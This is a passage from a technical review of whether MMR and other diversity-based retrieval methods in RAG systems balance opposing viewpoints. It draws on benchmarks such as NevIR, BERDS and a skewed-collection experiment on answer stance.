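People who agree often use similar wording, so an encoder can separate the camps without representing stance. In the car debate, supporters might write about "liveable streets" and opponents about a "war on motorists". MMR would then treat passages from the two camps as dissimilar, but an opponent's passage arguing that the ban made streets less liveable might still resemble those of supporters.

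Blair and colleagues found a modest link between embedding similarity and approval in 11 datasets from online deliberations, in which 1,462 participants wrote statements and rated or voted on other people's. With four encoders, participants' approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the fifth of statements closest to their own than for the most distant fifth.

They then took pairs of statements that a participant had rated differently, and checked whether the preferred one was closer to the participant's own. Across 25 encoders, average accuracy ranged from 52.7% to 65.2%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 62.9%, and Voyage-4-large, released in January 2026, scored 60.5%. Suppose MMR has chosen a participant's own statement and must pick between two equally relevant others. It takes the more distant one, which with Voyage-4-large would be the one the participant liked less about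 60% of the time. (The match with MMR is not exact. For encoders that treat questions and passages differently, Blair and colleagues encoded the participant's statement as a question, whereas MMR compares passages with passages.)

The average combines very different results across topics. OpenAI's encoder reached 79.6% on one survey about abortion but only 50.0%, no better than guessing, on Canadian electoral reform. An engineer who finds that MMR balances opinions on one dispute therefore cannot assume it will on another.

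BGE-large and all-mpnet-base-v2 did badly on the rewritten statements but scored 59.2% and 57.8% on the natural ones. Blair and colleagues conclude that almost all of the models' apparent sensitivity to opinion comes from wording that happens to correlate with opinion.

### Negation

Negation is the simplest way to reverse a claim, and retrieval encoders have long handled it badly. *NevIR* (2023) introduced a test with pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each pair has two questions, one for each document, and a system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random guessing scores 25%. A system that ignores negation tends to rank the same document first for both questions, so it can score close to 0%.

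The original study found that first-stage retrievers return documents with similar wording regardless of negation. When van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Reproducing NevIR*, they added newer systems:

| System | How it compares texts | Both questions right |
|---|---|---|
| DPR, the 2020 encoder of Karpukhin and colleagues | One vector per text | 6.5% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | One vector per text | 8.1% |
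| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | One vector per text | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | One vector per text | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Processes question and document together | 65.2% |
| o3-mini, an OpenAI language model | Ranks the documents in a prompt | 77.3% |

Only one of the study's 16 single-vector encoders, GritLM-7B, beat random guessing. A RAG system can use one of the stronger models to score relevance, but this doesn't change MMR's redundancy penalty if that penalty is still computed from embeddings.

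The test is only indirect evidence about viewpoints. It compares questions with documents, while the penalty compares documents with each other. A passage can also oppose a proposal without any negation, as in "The ban just moved the exhaust fumes to the ring road."

### Questions that ask for one side

If encoders register stance only weakly, asking for one side in the query may not help much. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Relevance* by adapting six datasets into a benchmark of 7,494 queries. Each query combines a subject with what they call a perspective, such as "Find a claim that opposes the argument".

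| Dataset | What the perspective specifies | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Perspectrum | A claim for or against an argument | 52.1 |
| AllSides | News from left-wing, right-wing or centrist media | 17.6 |
| Ex-FEVER | A claim that a text supports or refutes | 53.7 |
| AmbigQA | One reading of an ambiguous question | 55.9 |
| AGNews | The topic or location of a news story | 11.0 |
| StoryAnalogy | A story with similar entities, or an analogy | 86.1 |

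The score is the percentage of perspectives for which the right document appears among the first five results, averaged over subjects. Only the first three tasks involve taking sides, and Ex-FEVER concerns facts. Even a high score would not prove that a retriever distinguished the requested side from the other, because one that did not could still place documents from both sides in the top five.

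Adding a perspective to the query lowered average performance on every task except AGNews, in extreme cases by half. Zhao and colleagues had expected the extra information to help, and suggest that overall similarity outweighed the one or two words that specified the side. Performance may also have dropped partly because a query with no perspective is easier to satisfy if a document from any side counts.

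They also ran the queries without perspectives on collections with equal numbers of documents from each side. On Perspectrum, 55% to 66% of the successful results were supporting documents. The share was nearly the same for BM25, a keyword method that uses no embeddings (55.6%), as for DPR (55.5%), so embeddings cannot be the only cause. The query may partly explain the lean, because the version meant to be neutral is the claim itself, for example that schools should allow military recruitment. Chen and Choi likewise found that retrievers favour the side stated in a query.

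On AllSides, right-wing media supplied 38% to 44% of the successful results for five of the six retrievers, whereas an equal share would be 33%. The figure for the sixth, TART, was 67%, but this is unreliable because TART found so few of the correct articles.

Zhao and colleagues tried a correction that needs no training. It removes from each embedding the part that points in the direction of the perspective phrase's embedding **p**:

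$$\mathbf{q}_p=\mathbf{q}-\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{p}$$

Applying this to both queries and documents raised the average score of supervised SimCSE, the best retriever overall, from 44.3 to 46.4. Its score rose from 10.8 to 23.1 on AllSides but fell from 11.0 to 7.3 on AGNews. In a small test of 30 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo used the retrieved documents to write essays with an assigned stance. The correlation between the sentiment of the essays and that of their assignments rose from −0.02 to 0.21. Sentiment is a crude measure of stance, but the result suggests that a small change in retrieval can affect what the generator writes.

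The encoders in that benchmark are now old. *MULTI3IR* (2026), a benchmark of 104,900 queries from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, finds that existing multimodal retrievers still concentrate on a single perspective. However, its perspectives are facets of an open-ended question, not positions for and against.

### Stance that a classifier can recover

A weak effect on cosine similarity does not mean that stance is absent from the embedding. Cosine similarity gives every direction in the vector equal weight, while a trained classifier can give most of its weight to one. Logistic regression, for instance, estimates the probability that a text with embedding **v** belongs to one side as

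$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}+b)}}$$

and learns the weights **w** and the constant b from labelled examples. Suppose stance accounts for 0.065 of an embedding's squared length, as in the example about religion and politics. Reversing it lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.87. Along the stance direction alone, however, supporters are at about +0.25 and opponents at −0.25, so a classifier could separate them perfectly in this idealised case.

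*Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology* (2022) used logistic regression to predict, from a concept's embedding, whether it came from a left-wing or right-wing political forum on Reddit. The study also identified a subspace, a limited set of directions, in which the two sides formed clusters. Removing those directions from the embeddings generally made the predictions worse. The embeddings represented concepts as each community used them, rather than whole passages arguing a case.

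Blair and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They left Sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes to learn a linear map for each topic that reduced the embeddings to fewer dimensions. With one dimension, the method ordered 74.0% of the rewritten statements correctly, while ordinary cosine similarity ordered 48.3% correctly. With 20 dimensions, the method reached 81.1%. In the example about religion, the opposed variant's similarity fell from 0.87 to −0.74, and the agreeing variant's rose from 0.82 to 0.99.

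Ordinary MMR does not benefit from this information because it uses the cosine of the full embeddings. A map learned for the topic could replace Sim₂. Such a map, trained on about 50 labelled comparisons, outperformed a general encoder that Blair and colleagues had retrained for the purpose.

Instructing an encoder to match statements by stance may not work. Blair and colleagues instructed an instruction-following encoder based on Qwen2-1.5B to retrieve statements with the same stance and values. Its accuracy on the natural statements was 53.8%, the same as with a standard web-search instruction.

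### Retraining encoders to separate the sides

Ghafouri and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 on Kialo claims, pulling each claim towards the arguments for it and away from those against it. On debates not used in training, the difference between agreeing and opposing pairs rose from 0.004 to 0.44. This version trained a number of parameters equal to about 2% of the encoder's total, and its correlation with human ratings of general similarity fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Retraining every parameter raised the difference to 0.71 but cut the correlation to 0.63. Separating the sides more strongly made the encoder worse at recognising when two texts were about the same thing, which retrieval also requires.

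They tested the lightly retrained encoder on 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress. For the query "Abortion is healthcare", Democrats wrote 76% of the closest matches found by the original encoder and 91% of those found by the retrained one. The original's top results included Republican tweets saying that abortion is *not* healthcare. For "Abortion is murder", the Republican share rose from 67% to 80%, although the 80% figure is based on only 15 tweets.

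The improvement did not carry over reliably to other data. In tests by Blair and colleagues, this encoder averaged 58.5% on natural statements, compared with 57.8% for its base encoder. It did much better on Seattle's minimum wage (68.1% against 54.4%) and much worse on the personalisation of chatbots (36.4% against 60.4%). Retraining for negation has a similar limit. Van den Elsen and colleagues raised a single-vector encoder's score to about 50% on the NevIR test, but not on a second test, whose questions exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips.

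Blair and colleagues retrained Sentence-T5-XL on 750 artificial sets of statements that combined opposed opinions with similar wording. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 80.0% on the rewritten statements and from 65.2% to 68.6% on the natural ones. Even when the order is correct, the similarity scores can differ too little to have much effect on MMR. In the example about religion, the opposed variant now had a similarity of 0.79 and the agreeing one 0.81, so at λ = 0.5 the opposed variant's MMR score would gain only 0.01 over the other's.

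## Benchmark tests of the documents retrieved

Even if embeddings capture stance only weakly, MMR might still retrieve a wider range of opinions than top-k retrieval. A benchmark can test this directly by listing what a good selection should contain and counting how much of it each method finds. Most retrieval benchmarks list factual evidence instead of opinions, so they test how well MMR removes repetition, which is what it was designed to do. They also help to explain when MMR could be useful for disputed questions.

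### Coverage of factual evidence

Brouillette and colleagues compared selection methods on HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each question needs paragraphs from two different Wikipedia articles. Each method selected five passages from a pool of about 100. The table gives the share of the needed paragraphs in the pool that each method selected, and two measures of how spread out the selected embeddings were.

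| Selection rule | Needed paragraphs found | Average cosine distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k retrieval | 78.7% | 0.450 | 3.08 |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 78.0% | 0.463 | 3.16 |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8% | 0.505 | 3.38 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 58.6% | 0.574 | 3.73 |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 48.1% | 0.630 | 4.00 |
| DPP | 69.1% | 0.522 | 3.47 |
| Maxmin, which spaces passages widely and ignores the question | 45.7% | 0.625 | 3.85 |

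Every diversity method in the table increased the spread but found fewer of the needed paragraphs, with losses of 0.7 to 33.0 percentage points. Brouillette and colleagues suggest that the paragraphs a question needs lie close together near the question, so selecting from farther away replaces them with related passages that do not help.

Better tuning would not have changed much. Brouillette and colleagues calculated that if someone who knew the right paragraphs had chosen the best method and setting for each question, the results would have beaten top-k retrieval on only 5.8% of questions. Rescoring the pool with a slower model that reads the question and passage together helped far more. It raised the share of needed paragraphs found from 74.8% to 89.6%, where the total includes needed paragraphs missing from the pool. Adding MMR at its best setting after the rescoring reduced the share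 to 84.6%.

### When the pool contains near-copies

The HotpotQA pools contained almost no repetition. To test its effect, Brouillette and colleagues added copies of passages with their sentences reordered, keeping each pool the same size. They measured redundancy as the share of passage pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

| Near-identical pairs in the pool | Top-k retrieval | MMR, λ = 0.7 | Redundancy rule | How often the rule diversified |
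|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.12% | 76.7% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.30% | 71.1% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 81.0% |
| 1.2% | 54.5% | 73.3% | 73.2% | 90.0% |
| 14.7% | 52.6% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 92.9% |

MMR overtook top-k retrieval when between 0.12% and 0.30% of passage pairs were near-identical. A pool of 100 passages has 4,950 pairs, so this is roughly 6 to 15 pairs. Four near-copies of one article produce 6 such pairs and six produce 15, so a widely reprinted news story could easily reach that range.

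The test was deliberately harsh because half of the added copies were of the needed paragraphs, and these copies rank high and crowd out everything else. A more realistic test split the passages into overlapping windows of 60 words, as many RAG systems do. With 75% overlap, top-k retrieval found 75.0% of the needed paragraphs on HotpotQA and MMR found 76.6%. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four paragraphs, top-k found 73.2% and MMR found 85.0%. On SciFact, where most questions have only one relevant document, adding copies never gave MMR a significant advantage.

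The redundancy rule in the table is the Vendi score test from the invented examples. Here it switches to MMR when the top-k selection scores below h, the number of pieces of evidence a question requires, which is 2 for HotpotQA. Any threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 performed within half a point of the best. For questions that need one piece of evidence, the rule never switches to MMR, because a Vendi score cannot be below 1.

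Brouillette and colleagues took h from the benchmark's annotations, which a deployed system would not have. They restricted their conclusions to tasks where diversity is a means to a correct answer, and excluded open-ended questions where variety is valuable in itself. For a dispute, an engineer would have to decide how many viewpoints to count in h.

### Gains reported for DF-RAG and Vendi-RAG

Some RAG methods with a diversity step have produced better answers to factual questions. *DF-RAG* (Khan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) builds on MMR but adjusts the amount of diversity for each question. On questions that require reasoning, it improved F1 (a measure of word overlap between the generated and correct answers) by 4% to 10% over top-k retrieval. The researchers estimate that a perfect choice of diversity level would raise F1 by up to 18 points.

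*Vendi-RAG* (Rezaei and Dieng, 2025) selects documents by a weighted sum of their Vendi score and their relevance, with the weight on the Vendi score starting at 0.8. A language model grades the draft answer, and if the grade is too low, the system rewrites the query, adjusts the weight and searches again. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, the method answered 58.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 47.0% for Adaptive-RAG, an earlier system that also searches repeatedly. The paper's abstract gives a smaller gain of 4.2 points. On MuSiQue, Vendi-RAG scored 30.4% and Adaptive-RAG 29.6%.

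These gains are consistent with the losses on clean pools. Brouillette and colleagues point out that DF-RAG searches long texts cut into fixed-length pieces, which makes its pools redundant from the start, and that its main gains came from adjusting the diversity level rather than fixing it. Vendi-RAG adds grading and repeated searches, and Rezaei and Dieng did not test its selection step separately on a fixed pool, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from diversity.

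Neither result concerns opinions. Rezaei and Dieng describe their more varied documents as capturing "multiple perspectives", but they measured variety using the Vendi score and the largest distance between any two documents.

### Finding a counterargument

Two of the tasks that Brouillette and colleagues tested involve arguments. In one, ArguAna, the query is an argument and the system has to find the document that counters it. The score, NDCG@10, is 100 if the counterargument comes first, 63 if it is second, and 0 if it is not in the first ten. Top-k retrieval averaged 38.3, while MMR with λ = 0.5 averaged 0.2 and the DPP averaged 1.0.

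They argue that the counterargument lies right next to the query, so any pressure to spread out the results discards it. MMR's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the first passage selected has almost the same embedding as the query. Every other candidate's similarity to that passage is then about equal to its relevance, and at λ = 0.5 the two terms cancel. Being close to the query no longer raises the counterargument's score, and small differences between the two terms decide which passages fill the remaining places.

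This is strong evidence that a rebuttal can look like a repetition, as in the first invented example about the car ban. It does not prove that MMR returned only one side, because ArguAna gives no credit for any other opposing passage. The result also comes from a single run at one value of λ. On Touché, the other argument-retrieval task, the same setting reduced the score from 25.2 to 10.9, but that score measures how relevant the arguments are, not how balanced they are between sides.

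### BERDS, a benchmark of contested questions

Chen and Choi built BERDS to test whether retrieved documents cover the different perspectives on a contested question. It has 3,208 questions from three sources.

| Source | Questions | Perspectives per question | Where the questions came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 1,000 | 2.0 | GPT-4 wrote them from pairs of opposing arguments |
| OpinionQA | 1,176 | 2.0 | GPT-4 adapted them from surveys of Americans by Pew, a research centre |
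| Kialo | 1,032 | 2.9 | The debate website of the same name |

In BERDS, a perspective is usually a one-sentence stance. For "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?", the two perspectives are that it will do more harm than good and that it will do more good than harm. GPT-4 wrote most of these statements. About 9% of the Kialo questions, such as "What's the best Twitter/X alternative?", have several possible answers rather than two. BERDS counts different reasons for the same stance as one perspective, so it would not separate the air-quality and road-safety arguments for a car ban.

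Chen and Choi used three collections, all cut into 100-word passages: Wikipedia (22 million passages), a web collection called Sphere (906 million), and the pages Google returned for each question (about 4,500 passages per question). There were too many passages to label by hand, so they trained a language model, Mistral-7B, on 3,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 to detect whether a passage supports a given perspective.

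The judge agreed with human labels on 87.6% of 542 test pairs, but a judge that always answered "no" would have scored 83.2%, because only 16.8% of the pairs were positive. The reported figures imply that about a third of the judge's positive verdicts disagreed with the human label. The task was hard for people too, since a second annotator agreed with the first on 85.2% of the pairs that both had labelled.

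The main score is MRecall@5, the share of questions for which the five selected passages cover every listed perspective:

$$\mathrm{MRecall@5}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the five passages for }q\text{ cover all its perspectives}\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If a question has more than five perspectives, the selected passages need to contain only five of them. Chen and Choi also report precision, the share of selected passages that contain at least one listed perspective.

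### What MMR did on BERDS

Chen and Choi applied MMR to the 100 highest-ranked passages from each of three retrievers: the keyword method BM25, the encoder DPR, and the later encoder Contriever. They averaged the results over the three sources of questions.

| Collection | Retriever | MRecall@5, top-k | MRecall@5, MMR | Precision, top-k | Precision, MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 8.20 | 8.03 | 18.83 | 18.66 |
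| Wikipedia | DPR | 6.21 | 6.06 | 17.33 | 16.62 |
| Wikipedia | Contriever | 14.37 | 15.54 | 30.92 | 27.89 |
| Sphere | BM25 | 24.74 | 25.38 | 46.13 | 45.43 |
| Sphere | DPR | 3.86 | 2.60 | 11.00 | 8.16 |
| Sphere | Contriever | 30.64 | 33.55 | 55.31 | 54.39 |
| Google results | BM25 | 21.59 | 21.18 | 37.28 | 36.75 |
| Google results | Contriever | 26.44 | 26.56 | 50.51 | 49.33 |

MMR raised coverage in four of the eight settings and lowered precision in all of them. Most of the changes in coverage were small. The gain with Contriever on the Google results, for example, was about three questions in a test set of 2,406. The largest gain, with Contriever on Sphere, was about three questions per hundred.

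Chen and Choi suggest that MMR did little because passages with different content do not always express different perspectives. The fall for DPR on Sphere probably also has another cause. Only 11% of DPR's top-ranked passages contained any perspective, so MMR had few useful passages to choose from, and the passages that differed most from those already chosen may have been the least relevant.

MMR worked best with only a weak penalty. Chen and Choi tried five values of λ, from 0.5 to 0.99, on a separate set of questions. They chose 0.95 or 0.99 in seven of the eight settings, and 0.75 for Contriever on Wikipedia. They did not try 1, which would have turned MMR off. Even at 0.95 the penalty can change the order when relevance scores are close, since a passage that is 0.2 less similar to those already chosen can make up for being about 0.01 less relevant. But these results are little evidence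 about MMR at λ = 0.5. In the invented example where MMR removed the only opponent of the car ban, any λ of 0.95 or more would have kept that opponent.

### How much coverage was available

The pools often contained perspectives that MMR's selections missed. With Contriever on Sphere, the top 100 passages covered every perspective for 83.1% of questions. Five well-chosen passages would have been enough to do so for nearly all of these questions, but MMR's selections covered every perspective for only 33.55% of all questions. MMR closed about a twentieth of the gap between top-k retrieval and the best possible selection.

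Combining the top 100 passages from several retrievers raised the figure to 89.18% on Sphere, compared with 81.01% for the Google results and 62.74% for Wikipedia. These percentages are probably too high, because a perspective counts as present if the judge wrongly answers "yes" for just one of a hundred or more passages. Even so, missing documents seem unlikely to explain most of the failures on the web collections.

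Selecting more passages helped more than MMR did. When Chen and Choi took Contriever's top ten passages from Sphere instead of its top five, with no diversity step, full coverage rose from 30.64% to 45.67%, while precision fell only from 55.31% to 52.80%. The generator has to process twice as much text, but anyone proposing MMR for contested questions should compare it with simply selecting more passages.

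In April 2025, Chen and Choi published a revised version of their paper with stronger retrievers. The best full coverage with five passages rose from 33.74% in the first version to just under 40%. With ten passages, the encoder NV-Embed-v2 reached 55.49% on Sphere. Chen and Choi did not apply MMR to the new retrievers because of the computation required, so the BERDS results do not show whether MMR would help a strong modern encoder.

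### The lean towards the supporting side

The top-k selections were more one-sided than a simple model of chance would predict. On the ArguAna questions, which all have two perspectives, 58% of the passages that Contriever retrieved from Sphere contained a perspective. If each passage independently had a 58% chance of containing one, and the two sides were equally likely, five passages would cover both sides about 65% of the time. The actual figure was 38%. This may be partly because some questions had many useful passages and others almost none, but the selections also leaned to one side.

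Chen and Choi found that when the top five passages for a question with two perspectives covered only one side, it was significantly more often the side that would answer "yes". This was true of every retriever. They did not measure how common each side was in the collections, so the lean could partly reflect a greater number of "yes" passages there. MMR at λ = 0.95 or above would probably leave much of this lean in place, since it still gives relevance most of the weight.

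The wording of the query also influenced the result, an effect that Chen and Choi call retriever sycophancy. They replaced each question with one of its two statements and measured the lean as

$$\Delta=\frac{p-n}{p}$$

where p is the share of retrieved passages that support the proposition and n is the share that oppose it. If three passages support it and one opposes it, Δ is about 0.67. On Wikipedia, using the supporting statement as the query raised Δ for every retriever, and using the opposing statement lowered it. The other collections gave the same pattern, except for DPR on the web.

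### Searching once for each perspective

Because retrievers favour the side stated in the query, a system can use several queries to look for several sides. Chen and Choi tested this by asking GPT-4 to write a range of perspectives on each question, without showing it the benchmark's list. They searched with each perspective and took passages from the results in turn. This method, a form of query expansion, changed MRecall@5 as follows:

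| Collection | Retriever | Top-k | MMR | Query expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 8.20 | 8.03 | 10.39 |
| Wikipedia | DPR | 6.21 | 6.06 | 6.65 |
| Wikipedia | Contriever | 14.37 | 15.54 | 14.84 |
| Sphere | BM25 | 24.74 | 25.38 | 26.24 |
| Sphere | DPR | 3.86 | 2.60 | 2.01 |
| Sphere | Contriever | 30.64 | 33.55 | 33.74 |
| Google results | BM25 | 21.59 | 21.18 | 24.96 |
| Google results | Contriever | 26.44 | 26.56 | 24.83 |

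Query expansion improved coverage in six of the eight settings and precision in five. It was more reliable than MMR when the retriever was BM25, but the two were almost equal on Sphere with Contriever. Unlike MMR, query expansion can find passages that the original query would have missed.

Its success depends on the perspectives the language model writes. For the question "Does an increase in choice lead to unhappiness and stress?", the first three that GPT-4 wrote concerned paralysis, overload and regret, and all supported "yes". A search with those three queries would look for different reasons on the same side. For a question about whether a gun in the household makes people feel safer, one of GPT-4's first three perspectives supported "yes" and two supported "no".

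### Newer benchmarks and the meaning of "perspective"

Some newer papers discuss viewpoints but measure the variety of content. *Uncovering the Bigger Picture* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents NEWSCOPE, a system for finding varied news coverage of an event, as a response to the limited range of viewpoints in search results. NEWSCOPE retrieves relevant text, then groups sentences by meaning and reorders the results to add complementary information.

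The method scored higher on diversity than those it was compared with, without losing relevance. The three diversity measures were the average distance between results, the coverage of clusters of content, and the density of information. These measure semantic diversity, so a set of articles on a disaster could score well even if they all blamed the same minister. On HotpotQA, average distance rose as the selections lost needed evidence.

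*MULTI3IR* counts sub-questions as perspectives even when they involve no disagreement. For the question "Why are so few foods blue?", the sub-questions include why blue pigments are rare in nature and how people perceive blue food.

The benchmark may even omit some disagreements because of how it was built. Its creators used GPT-5-mini to extract perspectives from answers on Stack Exchange, then discarded any whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to another perspective on the same question. Opposing statements with nearly the same wording, like many of the pairs in BERDS, could exceed that limit.

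In the benchmark, the top ten documents covered at most 28.8% of the sub-questions when the original question was the query. When the researchers gave the same retrievers the sub-questions as queries, coverage rose to between 44% and 57%, depending on the retriever. They conclude that the embedding of the original question was the main obstacle. MMR, which the benchmark does not include, does not address this obstacle because it only reorders the documents that the first search returned.

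Asking a language model for more queries did not reliably increase coverage of the benchmark's perspectives, even after training on them. Among the top ten documents, this query expansion lowered coverage from 28.8% to 22.1% with one retriever, raised it from 21.8% to 25.8% with another and left it almost unchanged with the third. SPIN, a method that learns several ways to shift the query's embedding, raised coverage to between 34% and 38%.

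SPIN also improved coverage on BERDS without further training. With one retriever, the share of perspectives found in the top ten rose from 65.0% to 85.1%. With the other two, it started above 84% and rose by 1.4 and 2.6 points. This measure counts each perspective separately and requires a match with a listed document, so these figures cannot be compared with the MRecall scores above. The gains suggest that learning to search for different sub-questions can also help find different opinions.

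These coverage scores all measure the documents, not the answers a generator writes from them. In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) found that standard RAG systems do not make full use of varied documents, and that more diverse retrieval does not necessarily produce more diverse answers.

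## Experiments on the answers given after diversified retrieval

Two experiments compared answers written from MMR's selections with answers written from ordinary ones. They measured different things, so their differing results can both be right. Yang and colleagues skewed a document collection towards one side of each dispute and measured which side the answers took. They found that MMR roughly halved the resulting tilt in the answers. Hu and colleagues, who built an answering system called DIVERGE, added MMR to ordinary RAG and measured how much ten answers to the same question differed from one another. They found that the answers became hardly any more varied.

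### A collection skewed to one side

Yang and colleagues used 210 questions on 42 disputed topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control over the counter. Their collection combined about 52,000 general documents with 420 neutral passages from Wikipedia and short arguments from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public disputes. The arguments were almost evenly split before retrieval, with 738 supporting and 740 opposing.

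The researchers then added up to seven supporting texts per topic to one version of the collection and up to seven opposing texts per topic to another. A language model wrote the texts from ProCon material, and two people checked 252 of the 588 against their sources. They found support for every checkable claim, so the skew came from the proportion of arguments and not from false statements.

At the highest level, the added texts made up an average of 18.9% of a topic's arguments. A topic of average size starts with about 18 arguments on each side. Seven additions give the favoured side about 25, or 58% of the total, which is a fairly small majority.

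The encoder BGE-large ranked the documents for each question, and the top 20 formed the candidate pool. Five of these went to the generator, Claude Opus 4.8, with instructions to answer directly in three to five sentences, use only those documents, and not refuse or complain of thin evidence. These instructions probably made the answers depend more on which documents were selected than they would in a product whose generator can also use what it learned in training.

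The stance score is the average of the labels described earlier (+1 for a supporting answer, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an opposing one), leaving out refusals, blocked answers and labels that the software could not read. It therefore equals the share of supporting answers minus the share of opposing ones. A score of +0.373 on 209 usable answers means supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 78. There could have been 78 supporting answers and 131 neutral ones, or 143 supporting, 65 opposing and 1 neutral. A different model, GPT-5 mini, assigned the labels. In a check of 50 answers from the unskewed collection, 45 of its labels matched reference labels that one of the researchers had reviewed.

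With top-5 retrieval, the answers shifted in the direction of the collection's skew. The score was +0.043 without any added texts. As the average share of added texts rose from 6.4% to 18.9%, the score rose from +0.115 to +0.373 on the collection skewed towards support and fell from −0.129 to −0.325 on the collection skewed towards opposition. Answers from four other generators, made by DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot, also shifted with the skew, although those from Google's Gemma 4 did so only weakly when the added texts were opposing.

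### MMR, random choice and a quota

At the highest skew, Yang and colleagues compared top-5 retrieval with three other ways of choosing five documents. MMR, with λ = 0.5, and random choice both drew from the pool of 20. The third method was a quota of two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral.

The quota requires a stance label for every document. A small language model, trained on ProCon arguments about other topics, assigned the labels and got 90.5% of them right on the added texts. The highest-ranked documents with each label then filled the quota. If the pool of 20 had too few documents with a given label, the search extended to rank 50, and if that failed, the next document in the ranking filled the empty place. This last step was necessary in only 10 of 420 cases, always because there was no neutral document.

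| Selection rule | Score, skewed towards support | Score, skewed towards opposition | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 retrieval | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |
| Random choice | +0.330 | −0.234 | 0.564 |
| MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 | 0.345 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 | 0.115 |

The last column gives the gap between the two scores, which shows how much the answers depended on the direction of the skew. A constant leaning in the generator, the questions or the judge would shift both scores equally and leave the gap unchanged. By this measure, MMR removed about half of the skew's effect, random choice about a fifth and the quota about five sixths.

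Yang and colleagues did not directly test the difference between MMR and top-5 retrieval, and the 95% confidence intervals of their scores overlap slightly. But MMR brought the score closer to 0 by nearly the same amount in both directions, 0.176 and 0.177, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. MMR also improved the score more than random choice did, so disturbing the ranking cannot fully explain the improvement.

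The quota had a clear advantage over MMR on only one of the two collections. On the collection skewed towards support, the scores differed by 0.043, with a 95% interval from −0.062 to 0.149, so there may be no real difference. On the other collection they differed by 0.187, with an interval from 0.071 to 0.311. Part of that difference is because the quota's score was on the opposite side of 0 from MMR's. The quota's score was 0.110 closer to 0 than MMR's, but the researchers give no interval for this figure.

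The quota did not make the answers neutral either. When all five labels were correct, the answers scored +0.137 on the collection skewed towards support and +0.094 on the one skewed towards opposition. The second score is not clearly different from 0, but both are positive and close together, which suggests that evenly divided documents produced slightly supportive answers whichever way the collection was skewed. The cause could be the generator, the wording of the questions or the judge.

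Labelling errors also weakened the quota. For a question about digital voting, the quota selected two documents labelled as supporting, two labelled as opposing and one labelled as neutral. The two labelled as opposing supported electronic voting machines but argued for them by attacking online voting, and the classifier mistook the target of the criticism. The generator therefore received four texts for voting machines and none against. At least one of the five labels was wrong for 30.5% of the questions on one collection and 23.3% on the other.

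### Whether MMR kept choosing the same side

Yang and colleagues attribute MMR's remaining tilt to varied passages that support the same side. As evidence, they note that MMR selected fewer of the added texts than the quota did, yet left a larger tilt on the collection skewed towards opposition.

| Selection rule | Added texts among the five, skewed towards support | Added texts among the five, skewed towards opposition |
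|---|---|---|
| Top-5 retrieval | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| Random choice | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| MMR | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Quota | 1.18 | 0.99 |

The explanation is plausible, but this comparison does not establish it. Under the quota, an added text can only replace a document from its own side, so the balance stays at two against two. MMR reserves no places for either side. If it chose one added supporting text and its other four documents were evenly divided, the selection would have three supporting documents and two opposing ones. The selection could therefore be unbalanced even if MMR favoured neither side among the original documents.

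Dividing the gap between the two scores by the total number of added texts roughly measures the tilt per text. The result is 0.22 for top-5 retrieval, 0.23 for random choice, 0.18 for MMR and 0.05 for the quota. MMR's figure is lower than that for random choice, which suggests that MMR did not tend to fill its other places from the favoured side. However, answers may not respond in proportion to the number of documents on each side.

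MMR may have helped because it reached further down the ranking, where added texts were less common. On the collection skewed towards support, these texts took 35% of the places in the top five, compared with 25% in the random selections, which approximates their share of the pool. Any method that reached further down would therefore select fewer of them. With MMR, their share fell to 21%, below their share of the pool.

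MMR may have gone below the pool's share because the added texts repeated existing material. No two added texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95, so none was a near-copy of another. But the language model had worked from ProCon arguments on the same side, so an added text probably resembled some of the original documents. MMR balanced the invented selection about the car ban under the same condition, since the majority side there repeated itself. MMR would have less to remove if the majority drew on many separate arguments.

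MMR may instead have replaced added texts with neutral or barely relevant passages. An answer based on those might take no side and score 0, which would reduce the tilt without giving readers the opposing case. Yang and colleagues do not appear to report the stances of the documents that MMR selected or rate the quality of the answers based on them. Their classifier could also label those documents, and counting the stances would be a simple way to decide between the explanations.

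The comparison was also uneven because the quota could draw on the top 50 documents, while MMR had to choose from the top 20. In the two pools the researchers describe, the top 20 contained at least seven documents from each side, so the extra depth may rarely have mattered for stance. They do not report how often the quota selected documents below rank 20. Giving both methods the same pool would show whether the extra depth mattered.

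It is uncertain how widely the result applies, because the experiment used one retriever, one value of λ, English documents and one source of questions. Yang and colleagues also tested MMR with only one generator. The added texts were unusually uniform in length, at 45 to 82 words each, while the ProCon arguments ran to as many as 361 words.

### Telling the generator that the evidence may be unbalanced

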